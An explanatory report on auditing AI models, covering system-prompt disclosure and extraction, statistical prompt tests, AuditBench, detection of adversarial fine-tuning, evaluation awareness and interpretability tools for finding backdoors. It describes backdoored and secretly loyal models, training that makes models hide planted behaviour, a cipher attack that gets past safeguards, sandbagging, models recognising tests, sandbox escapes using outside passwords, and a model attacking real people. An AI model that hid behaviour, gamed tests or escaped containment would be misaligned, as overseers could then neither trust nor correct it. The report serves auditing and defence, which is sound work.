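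xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code that keeps a dated record of every edit. It also promised stricter reviews and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. But it never published the altered prompt, according to Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*. Grok gave users its own account of the instruction, which *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing “white genocide” into conversations* treats as unreliable because models can invent such things.

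*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Days later, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Because the instruction was published, outsiders could consider it as a cause, and Willison guessed that it was partly to blame.

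xAI gave a different explanation on 12 July. It said that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of them was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reports. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that this wording does not appear in the history of the published prompts.

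Outsiders could therefore see one plausible cause but not the text xAI blamed, and they could not check xAI's explanation. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand. Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live. This would show edits to the main prompt but might miss instructions added through other code.

Publishing the prompt worked better a few days later, when xAI disclosed a problem with the newly released Grok 4. When users asked for its opinion, the model sometimes searched for the views of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, and tried to match them. Anyone could read the sentence xAI added to the prompt to stop this and see when it was added.

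### What developers publish

According to Willison's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024), Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude chat products in August 2024. The company keeps old versions online, so readers can compare them. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Willison describes a public record of changes that he built from these pages and that updates automatically each day.

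The record shows that Claude Fable 5.1 got new rules against reproducing song lyrics within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. Anthropic also dropped rules that discouraged Claude from fostering dependency, for example by inviting users to keep chatting. Someone who read only the new prompt would have had no reason to notice their removal.

The published text is still only part of what Claude receives. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that its prompt updates do not apply to the API. Willison noticed the gap when Fable 5.1 described rules, absent from the published prompt, for ending abusive conversations. According to the model's output, the service adds separate blocks of instructions for features such as memory and web search.

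OpenAI and Mistral publish the instructions for their coding tools, Codex and Vibe. But most developers keep their prompts confidential, according to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), and some instruct their models not to reveal them.

Governments have mostly sought to have system prompts disclosed to evaluators and buyers rather than the public. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks developers of the most advanced models to give evaluators a specification that includes the system prompt. Neumann and colleagues note that the Code does not require a change log or a new evaluation when the prompt is edited.

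In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 lets companies that sell models to the government disclose a system prompt as evidence of political neutrality. Guidance issued that December lets agencies ask for the prompt, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, according to Lawfare. The Department of Energy sent its purchasing staff a letter about the guidance in May 2026.

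### Asking the model for its prompt

An auditor without the developer's help can ask the model to print its instructions, which often works even when the developer has told the model to refuse. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such attempts succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on commercial systems.

A model can make up a plausible system prompt, so auditors ask for the prompt in several separate conversations, in different ways, and compare the answers. Invented prompts would probably differ, so long passages that match word for word suggest that the model is copying a real text. Willison used this reasoning when several ways of prompting ChatGPT's study mode all returned the same instructions.

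The text a model prints may still not be the prompt in use. When Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, appeared to print its prompt, Willison noted that it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. A dishonest developer could also tell its model to recite a harmless version, and the model would then print the same text every time.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (*AISPA*, 2026) audited prompts for 88 commercial products, taken from six public collections of leaked or disclosed texts. To check that the prompts were real, they asked the collections' maintainers how they had gathered them and measured how much independent copies of the same product's prompt overlapped. The overlap makes it less likely that the prompts were invented, but it can't show that a company still uses the text.

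A language model picked out candidate instructions, six trained reviewers screened them, and all three experts had to agree before calling an instruction problematic. They found at least one instruction against users' interests in 34 of the 88 products. One prompt contained the instruction "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant."

### Testing whether replies fit the prompt

In 2025 Levin and colleagues proposed a statistical test called Prompt Detective, which doesn't depend on what a model reports about its instructions. Osei would need a reference copy of Heron running the declared prompt, which she can set up because she has the weights. Kröger and Barkett describe the test in these steps:

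1. Put the same questions to the service and the reference copy, several times each.
2. Use another model to turn each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Average the lists from each source, which gives *μ*₁ and *μ*₂, and calculate how closely the averages point in the same direction:

   similarity = (*μ*₁ · *μ*₂) ÷ (|*μ*₁| × |*μ*₂|)

4. Shuffle the replies to each question between the two sources many times, as in *Model Equality Testing*, and recalculate the similarity each time.
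5. If less than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a similarity as low as the real one, or lower, conclude that the prompts differ.

If 12 of 1,000 shuffles gave a similarity that low, the *p*-value would be 0.012 and the test would report a difference.

Kröger and Barkett used the test to look for political and religious steering. They compared replies under a neutral prompt with replies under an altered one, and included pairs of identical prompts to measure false positives. Each experiment used only five questions, which they asked the model repeatedly. The first two rows combine results from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

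| Change to the prompt | Altered prompts detected | Identical prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A religious outlook | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Hidden sympathy for a conspiracy theory | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Grok 4's published prompt, rewritten to favour conservative Christian views | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The conspiracy prompts told the model not to mention the theory, but the bias still showed in its replies to questions on general subjects such as inequality and education. A narrower instruction, such as one about a single company's products, might not affect answers on other subjects, so Osei would need to guess what to ask about.

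The test either finds a difference between two prompts or finds too little evidence of one, so it can't confirm that they are the same. A difference is also hard to interpret. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a prompt could make the test report a difference, so an honest change to the date or a tool description might too. Quantisation or a different temperature could have the same effect. An auditor who ran the test daily with a 5 per cent threshold should expect about 18 false alarms a year.

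Chen and colleagues designed a more forgiving test for companies that suspect a rival of copying their prompt. It checks whether the suspect's replies are closer to replies produced with the original prompt than to replies produced with an unrelated prompt for the same field. They collected 288,000 replies from four model families. The AUC averaged 0.876 when the original and the copy ran on the same model and 0.725 when they ran on different ones. Twenty-five questions, with three replies to each, were enough for reliable detection.

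The choice of questions matters because a prompt affects some answers much more than others. The prompt explained 42.9 per cent of the variation in answers to school mathematics problems but only 1.7 per cent for MMLU's general knowledge questions.

The test still recognised completely reworded prompts, with an AUC of at least 0.889. This helps to catch someone who copies a prompt, but it makes the test unsuitable for Osei, because if Tarnbrook secretly added one harmful sentence to Heron's declared prompt, the replies would probably still be much closer to those from the declared prompt than to those from an unrelated one.

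Someone who knows about the test can also evade it. On a task with short answers, adding one sentence that asked for a formal academic tone cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547, barely better than guessing.

### Attesting the prompt

If Tarnbrook ran Heron on attested hardware and the signed report also covered the prompt, Osei would not have to infer the prompt from replies. Customers could compare the prompt's hash with the one Osei had approved. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* notes that the strength of this evidence depends partly on keeping the list of approved hashes current, so Tarnbrook would need a new approved hash every time it edited the prompt.

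The report shows which software the machine started with. Nobody can approve a hash in advance for text that arrives later, such as search results or a customer's saved notes. Osei would have to review the program that assembles the prompt and check that it can't bring in instructions from anywhere else. This would be much more work than reading 900 words, but xAI said an update to code of this kind caused Grok's July failure.

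### Change records

An auditor in September may also need to know what the prompt was in May. Tarnbrook could log every version with when it went live and who approved it. If each entry included the hash of the one before, and Tarnbrook regularly published the latest hash, it could not rewrite an old entry undetected. Neumann and colleagues report that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency uses change controls for prompts in a trial where language models assess procurement applications.

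A change can bypass such a log, just as the person who edited Grok's prompt in May bypassed xAI's review. Saved replies can help reveal these changes. If Osei had collected Heron's answers every night and Prompt Detective found a sudden shift on a date with no log entry, she could ask Tarnbrook to explain it.

Lin and colleagues propose that developers submit their prompts confidentially to independent auditors before release and receive a public certificate if the prompts pass. The certificate would apply only to the wording the auditors had read, so it would need to include the prompt's hash and would be out of date after the next edit.

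### A complete prompt can still mislead

Even if Tarnbrook published every word that reaches Heron, a reader could still be wrong about what Heron would do. For example, the instructions xAI blamed in July encouraged bluntness, and a reviewer might have expected rude replies but not praise for Hitler.

Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt alone could explain Grok's racist output, because a small edit would not make other companies' models racist. If Bicking was right, the instructions brought out a tendency Grok had already acquired in training, and nobody could have found it by reading the prompt.

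Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions are a clearer example, because xAI did not attribute them to any instruction. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and then looked up those of its maker. Such trained habits can sometimes be guessed from a prompt. OpenAI's instructions for Codex with GPT-5.5 forbid talk of goblins, gremlins and raccoons unless clearly relevant, presumably because the model tended to mention them.

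Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 research papers and found contradictory evidence on how well system prompts control models. Some studies report that prompts reduce unsafe answers, while others find that models fail to apply rules in long prompts or follow a lower-priority instruction over a higher one. Neumann and colleagues criticise the US guidance for implying that reading the prompt is enough, and argue that disclosure should lead to tests of the model's behaviour.

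Heron's system prompt could include an instruction to write secure code, and Osei could not learn from the prompt that one odd phrase makes Heron write insecure code.

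## How much can an auditor learn by testing the model from outside?

Suppose Osei has confirmed that customers get the declared weights and system prompt. She still doesn't know how Heron behaves. Comparing its replies with those of a reference copy no longer helps, because the copy with the right hash contains the backdoor too. She has to send Heron inputs and look for behaviour that nobody declared.

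### Ways of questioning a model

She could ask Heron whether it has any hidden behaviours. The answer would be weak evidence, since a model can deny a behaviour it has or report one it lacks.

Auditors can learn more by exploiting how chat models process a conversation. Chat software joins the system prompt, user messages and model replies into one text, with markers showing where each turn begins, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers mostly train the model on what to write after the marker that opens its own turn. An auditor who can edit the raw text can make the model write from a different point, where that training may have less influence.

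Osei can use prefilling, which means writing the first words of Heron's reply. If she opens the reply with "I know I have the following biases:", Heron continues the sentence, and a refusal would no longer fit. She can also end the text at the marker that opens the user's turn, so that Heron writes the user's next message. If its training conversations featured an unusual kind of user, the message may resemble one from that user. Or she can leave out the markers and give Heron the start of a document, perhaps just the word "Dear". Heron then continues it as ordinary text and may write things it would not write as an assistant.

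Each technique gives the auditor leads that she still has to check. A clean model would probably also list some biases if she started the list for it, so she has to see whether the behaviour shows up in normal conversations.

Holding many conversations by hand is slow, so auditors often use another model to hold them. With Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the auditor writes a short instruction for each scenario, such as giving the model a chance to commit sabotage. An AI agent then plays out the scenario with the model over many turns, and a third model scores the transcript for concerning behaviour. Anthropic ran Petri on 14 leading models with 111 instructions and elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse.

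### AuditBench

It is hard to tell how well these techniques work on a commercial model, because nobody knows what there is to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted behaviours in 56 models for *AuditBench* and measured how often an investigator found them.

Researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is the same size as Heron, to act as a fictional assistant, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary replies. Others appear only in certain situations. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

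Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional assistant had shown it.

Many of the models then revealed the behaviour when questioned, which would have made the audit too easy. To prevent this, the researchers used an automated attacker to collect revealing replies and another model to rewrite them so they no longer revealed the behaviour. The milder form of resistance training used only the rewritten replies. The stronger form also used the original replies, labelled as bad examples. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two forms of resistance training gave 56 models.

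In a blog post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before resistance training, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour on about 51 per cent of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9 per cent. After the stronger training, the rates fell to about 2 and 1 per cent. An auditor who relied on direct questions would then have cleared nearly all the models.

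The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under test and set its system prompt, much as customers of most commercial services can. In 12 of the 13 set-ups, it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to stop and name ten possible behaviours, and the audit succeeded if any matched the planted one. With each set-up, the agent audited every model 16 times, for a total of 896 audits.

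| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Any of those three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them all and returns every result to the investigator. On average, the techniques were useless until they were applied in bulk.

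Success also depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in more than 80 per cent of audits of document-trained models, even after the stronger resistance training. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat on those models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

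AuditBench's encouraging results for models trained on documents may not apply to Heron, even though Heron's poison also came from documents. AuditBench's documents described the behaviour in words, whereas Heron's pair a phrase with bad code, so they are closer to demonstrations. Also, only one in four million of Heron's documents is poisoned, while AuditBench's models were trained on 40,000 documents about a single behaviour.

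The five tools that read or alter the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on document-trained models with the milder resistance training. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the milder training, and they did slightly worse than chat alone on models with the stronger training.

### What the success rates leave out

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator agent knew this, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would accuse a clean model. An audit could also count as a success with up to nine of its ten guesses wrong. Osei doesn't know whether Heron has a hidden behaviour, and she couldn't present a list of ten suspicions to Tarnbrook as a finding.

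In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

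Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually during training. But much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 are now available, so an AI investigator could probably do better than 58 per cent when testing from outside.

The researchers found a mistake in a dataset they had built themselves only by looking at how the models behaved. When they scanned 11,060 records of audits, they saw that some models didn't stop at the end of a reply and went on to make up the user's next message, a behaviour they had not meant to plant. They traced it to the data for the stronger resistance training, where about 11 per cent of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

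### When the evidence is there and the investigator misses it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator agent, by having a model judge whether a tool's output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test helped the agent little, a mismatch they call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often started the reply with words the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing.

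Other tools gave the agent false leads. Models that the researchers had pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have. Petri's transcripts helped the agent find one planted behaviour, agreeing with users even when they were wrong. It found this in 41 of 64 audits with the transcripts, compared with 17 with chat alone. But the transcripts made it worse at finding a model's strong concern for animal welfare, which it found in 37 of 64 audits, compared with 60 with chat alone. After reading the transcript summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often, and many of its questions were about ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself.

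The agent could also draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

With chat alone, the agent rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, since it had no reason to say that it worked at Anthropic. When a helper model had the model under test write users' messages, some of the invented users said they were from Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of the models with the milder resistance training.

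Osei would need similar luck with Heron. Even if it wrote a programmer's request containing the odd phrase, she would still have to notice the phrase among thousands of ordinary requests and test it.

### Agents that can also read the training data

Training data can reveal things about a model that chatting with it does not. OpenAI and other companies let customers fine-tune their models on uploaded examples, which a customer can misuse to remove a model's safeguards. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an agent to check fine-tuning jobs before anyone uses the resulting model. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the uploaded dataset and question both the original and the fine-tuned model. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

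They tested it on eight known attacks and five harmless datasets, with 20 audits of each. The attacks were hard to spot because no single example in the data looked harmful to an automatic filter. In one, the dataset taught the model a cipher so that it would answer dangerous requests written in code. The agent worked out the cipher from a few examples and used it to ask a dangerous question. The original model couldn't decipher the message, but the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer in the same cipher. The agent then decoded that answer.

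| What the agent could use | Malicious jobs detected at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| The dataset | 23.1% |
| The dataset and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| Both of these, and a set of harmful requests it could adapt to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All of these, a summary of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

Questions alone were nearly useless because most of the models behaved normally until someone used the right cipher, trigger or system prompt. The agent learned from the dataset which one to use. In the backdoor attack, for example, it identified the trigger in the data and then confirmed that the model answered harmful requests when a message began with that trigger.

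The 56.2 per cent figure is fragile because it depends on a single false alarm, which is all that a 1 per cent false positive rate allows in 100 audits of harmless datasets. With a threshold strict enough to rule out that false alarm, the full set of tools caught only 6.2 per cent of malicious jobs. Egler and colleagues got a steadier result by having ten agents audit each job and another agent review their findings. When the agents had only the dataset and could question both models, this arrangement caught 49.4 per cent of malicious jobs with no false alarms.

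Some false alarms had a real cause. For example, fine-tuning on a harmless Kashmiri dataset made the model occasionally answer requests it should have refused. The agent did worst on the number lists that pass on a trait through subliminal learning, where a reader can't see the trait in the data. Egler and colleagues also warn that an attacker could put text in the dataset to mislead the agent, although their attempts to distract it failed.

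Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors testing a model from outside could almost never detect a hidden loyalty with a narrow scope unless they knew whom it favoured, and they often missed it even then. Checking the training data did expose these loyalties.

Osei could use this kind of agent on Tarnbrook's example conversations if Tarnbrook also gave her Heron's weights from before fine-tuning. The agent would help less with the backdoor, which Heron acquired in the first stage of training. Both versions would contain the backdoor, so comparing them would not reveal it.

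### Models that recognise tests

Outside testing assumes that a model behaves in a test as it does with customers, which became harder to take for granted in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96 per cent of runs the model considered in its reasoning whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

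Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity review transcripts from its automated audits, and a judge model scored whether recognising a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from the company's system card. Recognising a test had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with the 96 per cent figure, which covers any run in which the question came up.

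cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that, a reader can't tell how far to discount the audit results.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent. The newer model may be much better behaved, but it was also more likely than earlier Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, so some of the improvement could come from recognising the test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes behaviour in the real world harder to predict. It rated the risk as low, drawing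 also on outside testers, monitoring during training and evidence from the model's internal activity.

A model that recognises tests can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A poor score on a test of a dangerous ability could therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that it held back. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that, according to Anthropic's 2026 risk report, models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts to make them harder to recognise. It also monitors models after release so that it doesn't rely on realistic tests alone.

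Bad behaviour in a test is still worth taking seriously. In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. In its reasoning, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

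A clean result is harder to interpret. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models for sabotage of safety research and found no confirmed instances. That is reassuring only to the extent that the models would have behaved the same way if nothing had suggested a test. The absence of any sign of a test can work like a backdoor's trigger, and an auditor has trouble creating those conditions because she is running a test.

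### Is outside access enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. AuditBench can seem to contradict this, because its three best tools worked from outside the model and the tools that read or altered internal activity did worse.

However, the two claims are compatible. Casper and colleagues asked whether outside testing is enough, while AuditBench compares tools with one another. Its best tool failed in 42 per cent of audits, even with ten guesses, and none of the tools helped much with the hardest models. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify sandbagging models.

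"Black-box" testing in AuditBench also includes techniques that an ordinary customer can't use. Writing the user's turn or removing the markers requires control over the raw text, which most commercial services don't offer. An auditor limited to chat is in the same position as the agent that succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. An auditor with the weights can run the model herself and use every technique in the benchmark, so the AuditBench results are no reason to refuse her the weights.

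Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark suggests that access to a model's internals doesn't automatically make an audit better. They had to filter the output of their tools for reading internals heavily before an agent could use it, and on many models the tools still hindered the agent. An auditor with a few weeks and a small budget would probably learn more from thousands of varied prompts. That advice is based on one base model, one small investigator agent and behaviours that researchers planted, and the benchmark didn't test other uses of the weights, such as fine-tuning the model to bring out hidden behaviour.

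The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence for Casper and colleagues' position, though the access that mattered there was to the training data. The agent caught almost nothing by chatting with the models until it could read that data.

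## What does reading the weights add?

Osei has Heron's weights, so she can run the model on her own machine and record everything it computes between receiving a request and answering it. She couldn't make sense of the weights by reading them, but researchers have found ways to interpret these computations. Some of these methods could in principle find a backdoor without anyone guessing its trigger.

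### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of Heron produces a list of several thousand activations for every token. Many properties of a text correspond to a direction in these lists, which is a pattern of increases and decreases that appears whenever the text has the property. The push towards cats in the number-list experiments was one such direction.

A probe is a small program that checks for one direction. A researcher records activations from texts that have a property and texts that lack it, and the program learns how much each activation counts:

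score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the activations, and the program learns *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and *b*. With three activations of 1.5, 0.4 and 0.2, *w* values of 2, −1 and 0.5, and *b* = −1, the score is 3 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 1 = 1.7. A positive score means the text probably has the property.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, cite a 2024 experiment in which probes accurately distinguished between a backdoored model's normal and triggered behaviour. They object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, and auditors rarely have such prompts. Heron's activations would look normal until someone typed its trigger phrase.

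A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone naming the properties first. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a long catalogue:

activations ≈ *s*₁ × feature 1 + *s*₂ × feature 2 + …

Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises using many features, so nearly all the strengths *s* are zero for any one token. A person or a language model then reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and labels the feature, for example "French" or "chocolate in recipes".

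*LLM Forensics* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to models with 1 and 8 billion weights. The models had a harmless backdoor that made them continue English text in French or German when the prompt contained a trigger. The autoencoders' features distinguished prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly, but a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off certain other features suppressed the backdoor, and switching some on produced French or German without the trigger. The researchers already knew the trigger, so the experiment shows how an auditor could study a backdoor she has found, which is easier than finding one.

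### Models that describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples, with questions such as whether the text that produced some activations was positive, or which words came before it.

They then tested the oracles on models that concealed information. Some of these models gave hints about a word, such as "gold", but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations. With models that secretly followed coded instructions, it succeeded 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent.

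Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that oracles make things up and give vague answers. Oracles are also hard to evaluate, because they may work out the original text from the activations and guess the answer from that. Improved training made them easier to use but only slightly more capable. An oracle can also miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what the oracle can put into words, so Heron could still have a backdoor even if an oracle didn't mention one.

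Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that needs no questions. They train two copies of the model together. One turns activations into a written description, and the other turns the description back into activations. The closer the result is to the original, the higher the score for the description:

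share recovered = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activations)

The tested versions recovered 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text, but their general themes are more reliable, especially when a theme recurs over several tokens.

Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The auditors suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

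The descriptions can also reveal that a model recognises a test even when it does not say so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. The descriptions showed signs of recognition 16 per cent of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was below 1 per cent for ordinary conversations with users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that these percentages are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how strongly the model suspects it is being tested.

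### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues built a model for testing auditing methods, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how it acquired that aim:

1. The first stage of its training included invented documents about a made-up Oxford study. According to the study, reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training, all share 52 preferences. These range from chocolate in recipes to not advising users to see a doctor.
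2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

An auditor wins the game by discovering that the model knows about these preferences and is exploiting them. Noticing the chocolate is not enough.

In earlier rounds, winning depended on access to the training data. Trenton Bricken and colleagues built an AI agent that could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but it failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first autoencoder was mainly a complicated way of searching the training data.

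The researchers then tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different sets of tools. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of audits when it could read activation descriptions, and in less than 3 per cent when it could not, even with other interpretability tools. The descriptions therefore helped, but the agent still failed about six audits out of seven. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not the aim behind them.

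Agents that could search the training data did better with the first-stage data alone than with all of it. When they also had the fine-tuning data, they mostly searched that, apparently because they expected the fault to come from fine-tuning. With only the first-stage data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Osei could make the same mistake by concentrating on Heron's 10,000 example conversations, the part of the data she can read, when the poison is elsewhere.

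### Comparing a model with its base

An auditor who also has the model from before fine-tuning can look at what fine-tuning changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even when it reads unrelated text. Their method has four steps:

1. Run 10,000 samples of ordinary text through both models and record the activations at the first five tokens.
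2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all the samples.
3. Insert the average difference into the model's processing of a short prompt and see which words it then predicts.
4. Add a magnified copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests, and read what it writes.

They tried this on a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. In step 3, the model predicted words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In step 4, when they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee". Here, access to the model revealed more than reading the number lists could.

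Minder and colleagues gave the results of these steps to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. A second model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that the agent had identified the broad subject.

| What the agent had | Broad subject found (grade 2 or more) | Many details found (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 questions to both models, no activations | 39% | 1% |
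| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and five questions | 91% | 30% |

The shift probably arose because every training example concerned the same subject, so the model could predict the examples better by always favouring that subject. Removing the shift made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text.

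This suggests that a developer could easily hide the trace by mixing ordinary text into the training data. When Minder and colleagues added 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 narrow examples, the trace shrank greatly, and when they added 40,000, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2. Mixing also made some models learn the intended material less well. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace, so Heron's varied example conversations would probably leave little too.

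Mixing ordinary chat into the fine-tuning data doesn't remove every sign of the other data. In the *Activation Oracles* experiments, one model's fine-tuning data was half ordinary chat, and the oracle still identified the other half as risky financial advice. The data for the models that hid a word was 90 per cent ordinary chat.

### Fine-tuning a fraction of the numbers

AuditBench, which found that tools for reading activations often did worse than outside testing, left out another use of the weights, which is to train the suspect model further and watch how it learns. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tune the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let training change only a random 3 to 25 per cent of the LoRA numbers. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer changes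 to show it openly. They measure this with a ratio:

recovered share = behaviour score after limited training ÷ behaviour score after full training

The first experiment used five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for instance by leaving out a safety warning, only when the system prompt said that nobody would review its replies. Ten ways of eliciting the behaviour, including prefilling, drew it out of both models at about the same rate. Fine-tuning 5 per cent of the weights drew it out more in the model with the hidden behaviour than in its partner, in all five pairs.

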